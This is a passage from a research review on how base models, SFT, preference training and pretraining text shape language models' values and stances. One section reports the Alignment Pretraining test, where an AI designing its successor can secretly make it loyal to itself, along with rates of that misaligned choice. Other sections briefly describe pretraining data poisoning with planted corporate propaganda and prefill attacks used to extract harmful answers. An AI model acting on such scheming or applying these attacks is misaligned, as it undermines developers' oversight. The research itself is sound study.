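U_inf is high when the phrase conveys to the listener how good the cake was, and U_soc is high when it makes the listener feel good. U_pre is high when the phrase makes the speaker appear to have a particular balance between these two goals. That balance, φ, runs from 0 for a speaker who seems to care only about kindness to 1 for one who seems to care only about information. The three ω weights measure how much U_inf, U_soc and U_pre each matter to the speaker, and α measures how consistently the speaker picks the best phrase. Murthy and colleagues estimated all of these from the language models' choices.

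The experiment covered eight combinations of starting model, preference data and training algorithm. The starting models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The preference data came either from UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset that rewards following instructions, truthfulness and honesty, or from HH-RLHF, a set of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. The algorithm was either DPO or PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model. Before preference training, each model went through SFT on the preferred responses.

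The weights changed most in the first quarter of preference training. In all four combinations of data and algorithm, Qwen ended with more weight on information and less on appearances than Llama. UltraFeedback raised the weight on information for both models, and HH-RLHF tended to raise the weight on kindness, but the models' overall profiles did not converge. Murthy and colleagues concluded that the starting model and its pretraining may matter more than the feedback data or the algorithm.

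As with the reward models, training started from chat models, but here the researchers did not test the pretrained versions, so the persistent difference could have come from Alibaba's and Meta's post-training. The paper reports no runs repeated with different seeds, and its error bars cover only three ways of framing the question. The models made only one pass through each dataset, which is light training compared with a developer's full pipeline. The evidence that the pretraining text was responsible is therefore weaker than in Christian and colleagues' study.

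The balance φ converged under PPO but not under DPO. After DPO, Qwen's φ was close to 1 with both datasets and Llama's was lower. After PPO, all four combinations of model and dataset ended near 0.7. The PPO runs all used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which is built on Llama 3 and was one of the ten that Christian and colleagues studied. The shared reward model could plausibly have drawn Qwen and Llama towards the same balance, but Murthy and colleagues did not vary it, so the algorithm itself could also be responsible.

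### Why preference training can leave differences in place

Some of this persistence may be a consequence of how preference training works. In Li and Liu's formula, two starting models that receive the same reward and penalty also receive the same addition to the log-odds of an answer. At the theoretical optimum, the difference between their log-odds is therefore exactly what it was at the start:

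Δ log-odds after training = Δ log-odds before training

The optimum for DPO has the same form. More training steps wouldn't remove the difference, because the procedure aims to keep it.

The percentages can still converge while the difference in log-odds stays the same. In the earlier example, the chat models made from bases A and B chose answer a about 75% and 23% of the time. If the penalty were half as strong, they would choose it about 99.8% and 98% of the time, so they would nearly always agree.

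Murthy and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for DPO and a much weaker penalty of 0.001 for PPO. The weaker penalty is another possible reason why φ converged only under PPO, though a single pass through the data probably left both algorithms far from their optimum. To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter could repeat the PPO runs with different penalties and with a reward model built on Qwen.

The formula doesn't apply to SFT or to training reward models, which usually have no such penalty. The gap that Christian and colleagues saw narrowing with more data could therefore have closed, which makes it harder to attribute the gap that remained in the Qwen comparison to the objective alone.

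### What a lasting difference implies about the remaining similarity

These experiments make it likely that the choice of base model affects a chat model's values even when the later training is identical. They don't show that pretraining also explains why different developers' models agree. Competing developers usually start from different base models, and whatever makes Llama favour "freedom" and Gemma favour "love" is a source of disagreement, so their agreement has to come from something they have in common.

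Cross-tuning can't identify that common source, because an influence that is the same in every model doesn't affect how the models group. In Itzhak and colleagues' data, models with different bases and different datasets still correlated at 0.26. The Gemma and Llama reward models also both favour communion words. On average, these made up 5 of the top ten answers from Gemma reward models and 3.67 of the top ten from Llama reward models, which had 2.33 agency words. The experiments concentrate on the difference between the two families rather than on the preference they share.

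The persistence of differences between base models indirectly supports the pretraining explanation. If post-training often fails to make different bases agree, strong agreement between finished models suggests that their bases already agreed to some extent. This inference relies on limited evidence for persistence, which comes from light fine-tuning and from tests of cognitive biases, single words and remarks about cakes. A developer's full post-training might overcome differences that survived one pass through a public dataset.

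Training on the same preference data narrowed the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models, and more data narrowed it further. This supports the rival explanation that developers who used similar preference data could have produced some of the convergence through post-training alone. To find out how much, researchers would need experiments that vary the post-training of a single base model, and others that vary the pretraining text different bases share.

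## Changing the post-training while keeping the base model

An experimenter can also post-train identical copies of one base model differently, changing the dataset, the algorithm or the order of the stages. If the copies' values differ more than those of runs that differ only in seed, the change in training caused the difference, and the size of the difference shows how much post-training can move that base model's values.

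The size of the gap still depends on how different the chosen datasets are, and the design can't reveal the base model's influence, because every copy has the same base.

### Two public datasets with different stances

*Value Drifts* used this design with four base models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. The researchers trained one copy of each on 255,751 examples from WildChat and another on 46,801 examples from Alpaca, a synthetic set of general-purpose instructions. They asked the study's 550 questions at checkpoints saved during training. GPT-4o classified the replies, and the researchers averaged its classifications for each topic to get three numbers that add up to 1, for support, neutrality and opposition. To check GPT-4o's classifications, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify 25,000 of the replies, and its classifications matched GPT-4o's on 93%.

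The study defines two measures of change. Drift magnitude is the change in a stance s over a stage of training:

M(s) = v(s, end) − v(s, start)

where v is the average probability of that stance on a topic. Drift time is the fraction of the training steps that pass before v comes within the 95% confidence interval of the highest or lowest value it reaches.

Training Llama-3-3B on WildChat raised its neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training it on Alpaca raised its neutral stance by 0.01 and its support for immigration by 0.15.

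Each figure is hard to interpret on its own because it compares a chat model with a base model whose off-topic replies may have counted as neutral. Subtracting one figure from the other removes this problem, since both chat models started from the same base and its value cancels. The two chat models differ in neutrality by 0.38 − 0.01 = 0.37, and the choice of dataset caused that difference.

The short drift time is less striking given the size of the WildChat run. At 128 examples per step, 9% of the run is about 69,000 examples, more than Alpaca contains. The researchers also saved WildChat checkpoints only every 500 steps, so they could not have detected a much faster change.

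The stances expressed in the datasets match the results. The researchers searched each dataset for examples related to the test questions and had GPT-4o classify them. It labelled 72.3% of the WildChat examples neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and the rest were balanced answers. Much of what Llama learned from WildChat was therefore probably to avoid taking a side.

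### Does preference optimization leave values alone?

The researchers then trained the SFT models further on two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO is a simpler variant of DPO that doesn't penalize moving away from the starting model. It only trains the model to make the better response's average log-probability per token exceed the worse response's by a fixed margin. The researchers concluded that preference optimization on such datasets changes a model's values little or not at all.

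The paper's results for UltraFeedback only partly support this. SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20. Both changes are larger than the 0.15 increase in Llama's support for immigration from Alpaca, which the paper counts as an effect of SFT. DPO left support for climate action almost unchanged but moved 0.10 from neutrality to opposition. On abortion, no algorithm changed any stance by more than 0.13. Preference optimization therefore had a smaller effect than WildChat had on Llama's neutrality, but some of its effects were substantial.

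*Value Drifts* attributes the small changes to the data, since the better and worse responses in most pairs had nearly the same stance. Training on such pairs could still make a model hedge less if the better response is usually the more direct one. That might explain the climate result, where most of the gain in support came from a drop in neutral responses. Sun and colleagues found something similar in Olmo, whose safety-related values fell during DPO mostly because it refused less.

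To see what a stronger signal would do, the researchers had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained one copy of an SFT model to prefer the supportive responses and another to prefer the opposing ones. For the Llama-3-3B model that had trained on WildChat, the probability of the stance that the training favoured changed as follows:

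| Topic | Favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Immigration** | Support | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| | Oppose | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| **Climate action** | Support | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| | Oppose | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| **Abortion** | Support | −0.01 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| | Oppose | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

After DPO, two copies of the same model took nearly opposite positions on abortion. Preference optimization can overturn the stances that SFT produced if the preferred and rejected responses in each pair take different positions on the issue.

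The differences between the algorithms are harder to interpret. DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, so it may have moved the model further simply because each step was larger. PPO had a weak effect, but the researchers found that a smaller penalty allowed larger changes.

PPO had a much larger effect on models that had been trained on Alpaca. When the data favoured opposition, PPO raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54 and to climate action by 0.42. The paper prints identical drift magnitudes for Llama-3-3B and Qwen-3-4B. At least one set is presumably a mistake, so it isn't clear which model these figures describe.

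Some evidence from a commercial model suggests that the training stages after SFT matter less than SFT itself. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* applied Gemini's SFT data to a version of the model that had only been pretrained. It concluded that most of Gemini's safety-related properties seem to come from pretraining and SFT together, rather than from reinforcement learning. This conclusion is limited to Gemini and leaves open how much pretraining and SFT each contribute.

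### Mixing opinions in known proportions

WildChat and Alpaca differ in many ways besides their stances. Liu and colleagues kept the questions and the number of examples fixed and changed only the answers. They used US survey questions on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans, people with more and less education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

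For each pair of groups, the researchers set aside half the questions and turned each of the others into 25 reworded versions for training. In the political experiment, this produced 2,500 examples from 100 questions. A proportion p of the examples had the Democratic answer and the rest had the Republican one, with p varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. All three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, went through five training paths: SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. In paths with more than one stage, every stage before the last normally used a balanced mixture.

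If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which a model gives the first and second group's majority answer, its agreement score is

Agr(p) = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

A model amplifies the imbalance in its data if its score is further from 0.5 than p is, on the same side. The amplification score measures by how much:

Amp(p) = Agr(p) − p if p > 0.5
Amp(p) = p − Agr(p) if p < 0.5

When 60% of the examples had the Democratic answer, Llama's agreement score after SFT was 0.72, or about 72 of the 100 training questions. Its amplification score was 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12. When 40% of the examples had the Democratic answer, its agreement score was 0.26, so its amplification score was 0.40 − 0.26 = 0.14.

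The scoring should produce some amplification because it counts only the option that the model rates highest. If a question has the Democratic answer in 15 of its 25 versions, a model that learned this 60–40 split perfectly would still choose the Democratic answer every time. If the researchers assigned the answers to examples at random, about 15% of the questions would have a Republican majority by chance, and a model that always followed the majority would score about 0.85. Llama's score of 0.72 is between this and the 0.60 in the data.

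Liu and colleagues tested the scoring by comparing the models' full probability distributions with the groups' answers. Amplification was lower on this measure, especially after SFT, but was still present. Amplification nearly disappeared when the models were trained on written reasoning and had to reason before answering.

On questions used for training, the average amplification was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of base model, pair of groups and training path. The largest possible value was 0.25. The base model made little difference, with averages from 0.10 to 0.13 across the three base models. The training path mattered more, with averages from 0.04 to 0.17 across the five paths. On held-out questions, agreement still moved towards the group with more examples, but usually by less than the imbalance in the data.

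Changing the seed had a small effect by comparison. In the political experiment, the typical standard deviation of the agreement score across three seeds was between 0.01 and 0.08, depending on the model and path, while changing the mixture moved Llama's score across almost the whole scale. The pattern remained after adding five general-knowledge questions for every opinion example, though a commercial dataset would probably contain a much smaller share of opinions.

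It is also unclear whether the models learned opinions at all, which matters more for a claim about values than the exact amount of amplification. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the trend usually reversed too, so a model trained on more Democratic answers then gave fewer of them. The models seem to have learned partly which option number to choose. Free-form answers like those in *Value Drifts* are better evidence of whether a model has learned opinions.

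### Removing a preference that a model already has

Developers often train a model that already has preferences, perhaps from another company's post-training. Liu and colleagues imitated this with eleven versions of Llama whose political leanings, set by SFT, ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. They trained each version further on each of the eleven mixtures and looked for one that brought the version's agreement score to 0.5. They repeated the experiment with Qwen and OLMo.

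| Training path | Average amplification | Starting models (of 11) that no mixture made neutral |
|---|---|---|
| **SFT** (twice in the removal test) | 0.15 | 0 |
| **SFT, DPO** | 0.17 | 2 at most |
| **SFT, GRPO** | 0.09 | 2 at most |
| **SFT, DPO, GRPO** | 0.04 | 4 to 8 |
| **SFT, GRPO, DPO** | 0.13 | 0 to 7 |

The amplification column averages over all three pairs of groups and all three base models. The last column gives the range across the base models for the political questions.

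A second round of SFT on a mixture of between 40% and 60% Democratic answers removed any preference, regardless of where the model started. DPO preserved more of the original leaning. The Llama version trained only on Republican answers still leaned Republican when 60% of the DPO pairs preferred the Democratic answer. It became roughly neutral at 70% and leaned Democratic at 80%.

GRPO could not make this version neutral even when it rewarded only Democratic answers. This is probably because GRPO trains a model by comparing answers the model generates, eight at a time in this experiment. If a model gives the Democratic answer 0.1% of the time, only about 0.8% of groups of eight contain one. In almost all groups, no answer is rewarded, so the model has no better answer to learn from. DPO and SFT avoid this problem because their training data contain the Democratic answer.

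In Li and Liu's formula, persistence comes from a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. Liu and colleagues set that penalty to zero for GRPO, so persistence in this experiment has a different cause. The comparison with SFT isn't entirely fair, because the learning rate for SFT was 40 times as high as for DPO and GRPO.

The researchers found a similar contrast between SFT and the other methods when they started from the instruction-tuned versions of the three models. After SFT, these models' agreement scores differed by only 0.02 on average from those of models that started as bases. The differences were larger after DPO and GRPO. On questions that the new data covered, SFT seems to have replaced most of what the models had learned from the developers' own post-training.

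Two models with the same final score could have reached it in different ways. Liu and colleagues tested this by halving the weight changes from the last stage of training. In two-stage models whose last stage had reversed an earlier preference, about half of the answers that matched the group the model now favoured switched to the other group's answer. When both stages had favoured the same group, at most 1% switched. A similar test could help find where a value came from in any model whose developer releases a checkpoint from before the last stage.

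### Who wrote the examples?

Much of the "SFT effect" in *Value Drifts* may come from distillation. GPT-3.5 generated the replies in WildChat, and text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, generated those in Alpaca, so Llama and Qwen were learning to reproduce the output of OpenAI models.

Comparing the WildChat and Alpaca runs can't isolate the teacher's effect, because the runs differed in other ways too. WildChat has real users' requests, Alpaca has invented tasks, and the WildChat run was more than five times as long. To isolate the teacher's effect, an experimenter could have several models with different stances answer the same WildChat requests, then train a separate copy of the same base model on each set of answers. Training another copy on answers written by people would show what happens without a model as the teacher.

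Examples chosen for their neutral content may still pass on some of the teacher's habits. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that removing examples with an undesirable property from SFT data often works surprisingly poorly. The researchers studied three traits they call hereditary, including a tendency to express negative emotion, which appeared in Gemini after SFT alone but not in other models.

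Liu and colleagues largely avoid this problem in their main experiments. GPT-5.6-Sol reworded the questions, but the answers came from human surveys, and the wording was the same in every mixture. Their results are the better evidence that SFT examples can determine a model's answers without the influence of a teacher's preferences. They don't show that human-written data produced the stances of any released assistant.

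The confound also affects how to describe convergence between developers. If two companies post-train on WildChat and their models become similarly neutral, the cause is both the shared data and the shared teacher.

### Why other studies find that the base model matters more

These results seem to conflict with other studies. Itzhak and colleagues found that models grouped mainly by base model, and both Christian and colleagues and Murthy and colleagues found differences between base models that remained after identical training. However, the studies used different tasks.

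| Study | Trait | Training data | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Itzhak and colleagues** | Cognitive biases | Two general instruction datasets | Whether models group by base or by data |
| **Christian and colleagues** | Ranking of words such as "love" and "freedom" | The same preference pairs for each base | Gap remaining between bases |
| **Murthy and colleagues** | Weight on honesty and kindness | Two general preference datasets | Differences between two models' weights |
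| ***Value Drifts*** | Stances on 11 topics | Two general SFT datasets, then preference pairs | Change in average stance |
| **Liu and colleagues** | Agreement with a group's opinions | Opposite answers to the same questions | Share of answers matching each group |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how relevant the data were to the trait being measured. General instruction data have little to do with cognitive biases, whereas Liu and colleagues' models were trained on 25 versions of every covered question, three times each. A base model could easily determine the biases while having almost no influence on the answers to those questions.

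The amount of training is a weaker explanation. Itzhak and colleagues trained on up to 350,000 examples per dataset, while Liu and colleagues changed their models' answers almost completely with 2,500. Both mainly used LoRA, and when Liu and colleagues trained all the weights of a smaller Qwen model, the overall pattern was the same. The narrowing gap between Christian and colleagues' reward models suggests that more training would matter if it included more relevant examples.

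The post-training method also matters. Liu and colleagues found that DPO tends to preserve a model's existing leaning, while SFT overwrites it. Persistent differences are therefore less surprising in studies of preference training, such as those by Christian and colleagues and Murthy and colleagues, which both started from finished assistants. Preference training can't explain Itzhak and colleagues' result, since they used SFT.

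The choice of statistic could produce the same conflict even in a single set of models. Suppose base A supports three policies with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and base B supports them with probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Dataset X raises every probability by 0.2, and dataset Y leaves them unchanged. The average probability is 0.7 for both models trained on X and 0.5 for both trained on Y, so only the dataset seems to matter. But the two models made from A have a correlation of 1 with each other and −1 with the models made from B, so correlations show only the influence of the base.

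*Value Drifts* and Liu and colleagues both report averages over many questions. Two models with an agreement score of 0.5 could side with the Democrats on opposite halves of the questionnaire and never give the same answer. Similar averages for Llama and Qwen after identical training therefore don't show that the models share values. Both studies trained several base models on the same data, so comparing the models' answers question by question would turn the studies into cross-tuning experiments.

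The statistic isn't the whole explanation either, since Huang and Cai compared individual questions and still found post-training the better predictor. Their result fits the idea that the base model supplies a default that post-training replaces where its examples are relevant.

An experimenter could test that idea by training several bases on several datasets and counting the related training examples for each question, using the kind of search that *Value Drifts* used to estimate its datasets' stances. If the idea is right, models that share a dataset should agree most on the questions with many related examples, and models that share a base should agree most on the questions with few. The idea is wrong or incomplete if the base still influences answers more than the dataset does on questions with many related examples, or if the dataset has more influence on questions with none.

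## Varying the pretraining data while holding the rest fixed

A base model may have default preferences that post-training only partly replaces. The most direct way to test whether its pretraining text produced these preferences is to pretrain two models in the same way on corpora that differ only in the suspected text, give both the same post-training, and ask both the same questions.

Few researchers can afford to run this experiment. The 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Alignment Pretraining* each took about 20,000 hours of processor time. At about $2 an hour, the price implied by Ettinger and colleagues' figures for Olmo 3, each model would cost about $40,000. Training models on two corpora, with three random seeds for each, would cost about $240,000. Smaller models are far cheaper, but their values are harder to measure. They often fail to answer in the requested format, and their preferences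 may be so weak that researchers have to look for them in token probabilities.

### What the open model suites fix and vary

Some developers have already trained sets of models that differ in controlled ways. Researchers can download both the weights and the pretraining text for the Pythia, PolyPythia, DataDecide, OLMo and Apertus models.

| Suite | Parameters | What it fixes | What it varies | Saved checkpoints | Contrast it permits |
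|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia** | 70 million to 12 billion | The corpus (the Pile) and its order | Size; whether the corpus contains duplicates | 154 per model | Small and large models with the same reading |
| **PolyPythia** | 14 to 410 million | The corpus and architecture | Initial weights and data order | 154 per run | The noise ceiling for pretraining |
| **DataDecide** | 4 million to 1 billion | The architecture and training recipe | 25 corpora; size; seed | Throughout training | One corpus swapped for another |
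| **OLMo 2** | 1 to 32 billion | Broadly the same recipe at each size | Size; training stage | Throughout training | The same model before and after a stage |
| **OLMo 3** | 7 and 32 billion | One base model for several kinds of post-training | Size; training stage; post-training | Throughout training | Different assistants from one base |
| **Apertus** | 8 and 70 billion | Broadly the same recipe at both sizes | Size; training stage | Throughout training | A second fully open lineage to set beside OLMo |

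DataDecide comes closest to the direct test, but its largest models have only a billion parameters. PolyPythia provides the complementary control by keeping the corpus fixed. Most of its runs change the initial weights and the data order together, but at 160 million parameters some runs change only one of them. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used both suites to separate the effects of initial weights, data order and corpus on how traits pass between models.

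OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 are not a controlled pair, since their developers changed the text, parts of the architecture and the post-training between generations. Architecture alone can make a large difference. *Cracks in the Foundation*, by Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, describes 26 models of about 7 billion parameters trained on the same text in the same order, with variations in details such as how each model normalizes its internal numbers. Scores on a test of long documents ranged from 29.9 to 56.4, although the models had scored similarly on standard tests before the long-document training stage. The experiment took over 170,000 processor-hours and did not measure values, but it shows that differences between two base models may not all come from the text.

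### Adding and removing text about AI

Web corpora contain a lot of writing about AI, from safety research to films in which a computer attacks its crew. *Alignment Pretraining* tested whether models learn from this writing what behavior to expect of an AI assistant. The researchers compared four models, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens from the DCLM web collection and then mid-trained on 50 billion.

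The researchers trained one model on the unfiltered text. For another, they used a list of terms to remove documents about AI, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining data, and replaced them by repeating remaining documents. They trained the other two models on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and behaves well for one model's training set or badly for the other's.

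The test had 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own. For 2,671 of the scenarios, the researchers had generated thousands of synthetic documents about similar situations. They wrote none for the other 1,503. The base models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
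|---|---|---|
| **Unfiltered** | 45% | 40% |
| **Documents about AI removed** | 31% | 22% |
| **Badly behaved AI added** | 51% | 40% |
| **Well-behaved AI added** | 9% | 6% |

The removal experiment is the most informative about value similarity, because almost every developer's web text includes discussion of AI. Removing that discussion lowered the rate by 14 to 18 points, so ordinary text about AI probably influences how base models expect an assistant to act. The additions instead show how much deliberately written text can change a model.

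All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The effect of those documents therefore survived post-training. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model, whereas before post-training it had chosen it more often. Testing only the base models would therefore have shown the wrong direction for this second effect. The researchers suggest that post-training may remove behaviour more easily when a model has seen it often.

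Each model had a single seed. The models were also imperfectly matched, because the unfiltered model came from a checkpoint of an earlier project and the runs with added documents used a different data order. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic requests, rather than deception or power-seeking. Post-training that covered those subjects might erase more of the difference.

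Chat models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, wrote the synthetic documents. Some of the fall from 45% to 9% could therefore come from distillation, with the new model learning the chat models' dispositions as well as the stories. The removal experiment doesn't have this problem, but its list of terms probably also filtered out web pages that quote chatbots, so it can't separate the influence of what people write about AI from that of what AI writes.

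### A preference that SFT mostly erased

Preferences planted in pretraining don't always last. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included a small amount of writing favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to two statements that differed only in the company names. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

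When the planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens, it raised the base models' scores by 18.6 to 20.7 points across model sizes. SFT on general chat and safety data removed much of this gain, especially in the larger models. The smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, while the largest kept 2.6 of 19.0. In a version without question-and-answer labels in the planted text, the largest model kept none of its gain.

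The SFT data presumably said little about Citroën or Renault, which counts against the idea that post-training replaces a base model's preferences only where its examples are relevant. However, the researchers tested each base model in the format of the planted text and each SFT model in a chat format. The larger models may have kept some of the preference without showing it in the chat format.

The variety of the text could explain why these preferences faded while those in *Alignment Pretraining* lasted. Graf and colleagues used only 40 short examples for each pair of companies. At 0.1% of about 52 billion tokens, the largest model must have been trained on each example roughly 20,000 times, and may have learned the wording more than a general opinion. *Alignment Pretraining* used millions of documents about AI in many forms, including news articles, lectures and science fiction. Familiarity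 with the test format could also explain the difference, because the *Alignment Pretraining* models were trained on multiple-choice questions during both mid-training and SFT. An experimenter could separate these explanations by planting the same opinion in either 40 or 40,000 documents and testing every model in both formats.

### Continuing the pretraining of an existing model

An approach that needs less compute is to continue pretraining an existing base model on chosen text. Feng and colleagues did this with partisan text in 2023. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, which had seen relatively little Chinese. They continued pretraining copies of it, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news articles scripted by the Chinese government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random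 sample of Chinese web pages. They then gave each copy standard post-training in English.

All three sets made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to China's government, but the scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. The matched news articles make this a better test than a before-and-after comparison, because a difference in subject matter can't explain why the scripted articles had more influence.

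The same text could plausibly influence models from different developers. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open web corpus, shared long passages with scripted or state-curated news. Several commercial models also completed distinctive phrases from this news 3% to almost 10% of the time, so they had probably seen it in training.

Continued pretraining may exaggerate the influence of text that would normally be scattered through a corpus. In *Alignment Pretraining*, synthetic documents changed the base model most when added late. After post-training, a model that had received 500 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AI at the very end of its training chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had received about ten times as many throughout. Text at the end can still have a large effect on behaviour,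 even if persona vectors appear very early in pretraining, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues found.

### Comparing a model's stances with its text

When changing the corpus is too expensive, researchers can at least check whether a model's opinions match it. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) compared models' views on 32 US Supreme Court cases with those in five corpora. Xu and colleagues searched each corpus for documents about each case and had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the court's decision. The views of two OLMo assistants correlated at 0.57 and 0.63 with those in Dolma, their pretraining corpus. They did not correlate significantly with the views in OLMo's post-training data, possibly because instruction data seldom discuss court cases.

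*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) covered more of the training process. It used language models to classify samples of the text that OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia were trained on. In OLMo 3's main pretraining corpus, 3.84% of the documents leaned left and 2.17% leaned right, a left-to-right ratio of 1.77. The SFT data contained less political text, but its left-to-right ratio was 6.28.

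For eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, they also counted the documents that supported a policy (S) and those that opposed it (O). The stance of a dataset is

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

If 300 documents support a policy and 100 oppose it, the stance is 0.5. The researchers measured the models' stances by sampling 2,160 answers to each of 239 statements from European voting-advice websites.

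The stances of OLMo 3's base model correlated at 0.92 with those in its main corpus, and the SFT model's stances correlated at 0.96 with those in the SFT data. OLMo 3 leaned the same way at every stage, though less strongly before post-training. This is consistent with pretraining supplying the direction and post-training strengthening it. But each correlation rests on only eight issues. Pythia's correlation was 0.66, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.93, because many of its answers were invalid.

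There is a more basic problem, which is that the four pretraining datasets correlated with one another at 0.96 on average. If a model correlates at r₁ with its own corpus, and that corpus correlates at r₂ with another, the model's correlation with the other corpus can be no lower than

r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

With r₁ = 0.92 and r₂ = 0.96, the minimum is about 0.77, so OLMo 3 would match a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. Xu and colleagues' results show the same pattern. Six of their eight models correlated significantly with Dolma, including GPT-4o, whose training data are secret, but only the two OLMo models are known to have been trained on it. A high correlation is consistent with the text being the cause, but it can't show which text was responsible or rule out another cause, such as similar post-training.

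### Corpora that are not independent

Ceron and colleagues chose those three models because their training datasets don't overlap. Other pairs are less suitable because they share data. OLMo 3 shares seven datasets with SmolLM3, seven with Marin 8B and two large ones with Apertus 8B. A researcher who found similar values in OLMo 3 and Apertus could not treat them as models trained on separate data.

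Datasets with different names can also contain the same web pages. The corpora for OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia all draw partly on Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Many of the 25 DataDecide corpora do too, so swapping one for another mainly tests different ways of filtering the web and can't show the influence of pages they all contain. Before calling two corpora different, a researcher should count the pages and near-copies they share, particularly among documents related to the questions.

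Recent web corpora also have chatbot output in common. A corpus collected in 2026 contains more of it than one collected in 2020, but comparing the two can't separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of when it was collected. The Pile is still useful because it dates from 2020, before ChatGPT. Its documents leaned the same way as those in the newer corpora on all eight of Ceron and colleagues' issues, with 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Chatbots therefore can't have created this slant in web text, although they may have added to it. A cleaner experiment would take one recent corpus and replace the pages that chatbots probably wrote with human writing on the same subjects.

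Pretraining can also include distillation directly. A model normally learns only from the token that comes next in the text, with a loss of

−log p(next token)

When a developer trains it on a teacher's probabilities instead, the loss covers every token v in the vocabulary:

−Σ p_teacher(v) log p_student(v)

Suppose a web page says that the greatest thing ever is money. Ordinary training makes only "money" more likely. If the teacher gives "love" a probability of 30% at that point, the student also learns to predict "love", though the word isn't on the page.

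Google trained the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters in this way, using a larger model as the teacher. Christian and colleagues found that the pretrained Gemma 2 2B already ranked words such as "love" and "freedom" differently from Llama. This is one of the better pieces of evidence for a pretraining cause, but it is weakened because the difference could have come from the teacher rather than the text. If Google had already post-trained that teacher, the preference might have begun in the teacher's post-training. Removing documents from the student's corpus would be a poor test for a model trained this way, because the teacher's probabilities could still convey what it had learned from those documents.

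### Swings between neighbouring checkpoints

Two models trained on perfectly matched corpora may still differ because their training stopped at different points. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B simple sums after worked examples whose answers were 1, 2 and 3. A checkpoint could solve the new sum or continue the sequence with 4. Accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

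These tests measure how a model generalizes, not what it prefers, but some of the results concern its dispositions. Fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints more misaligned on unrelated questions and others slightly safer. Differences between checkpoints also lasted through post-training. The researchers gave checkpoints from 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens the same post-training, then tried to get harmful answers by writing the start of the model's reply. The earlier checkpoint resisted 53% of the time and the later one 21%.

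Comparing only the final checkpoints of two runs could therefore show a difference in values that was absent or reversed slightly earlier in training. Suppose a model's rate of misaligned choices varied between neighbouring checkpoints with a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between two checkpoints, one from each run, would then have a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the 14-point effect of removing text about AI would be only twice that. Averaging the scores of ten checkpoints from each run would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to about 2.2 points, if the variations were independent.

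We don't yet know how much values really swing between checkpoints. Wen and colleagues found that a checkpoint that did badly on one dataset often did well on another of the same type, so an average over thousands of varied scenarios may be fairly steady. Swings on individual questions would still lower the correlation between two models' answers. Testing more checkpoints from one run doesn't replace training with more seeds, because those checkpoints all started from the same weights.

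### Testing a cause that every developer shares

To test an influence found in every web corpus, researchers need to remove the suspected text from one model's pretraining data and measure how much less that model resembles other developers' models, as in the earlier example of base model C. The comparison should include several of those other models, as well as several seeds trained with the text and several without it.

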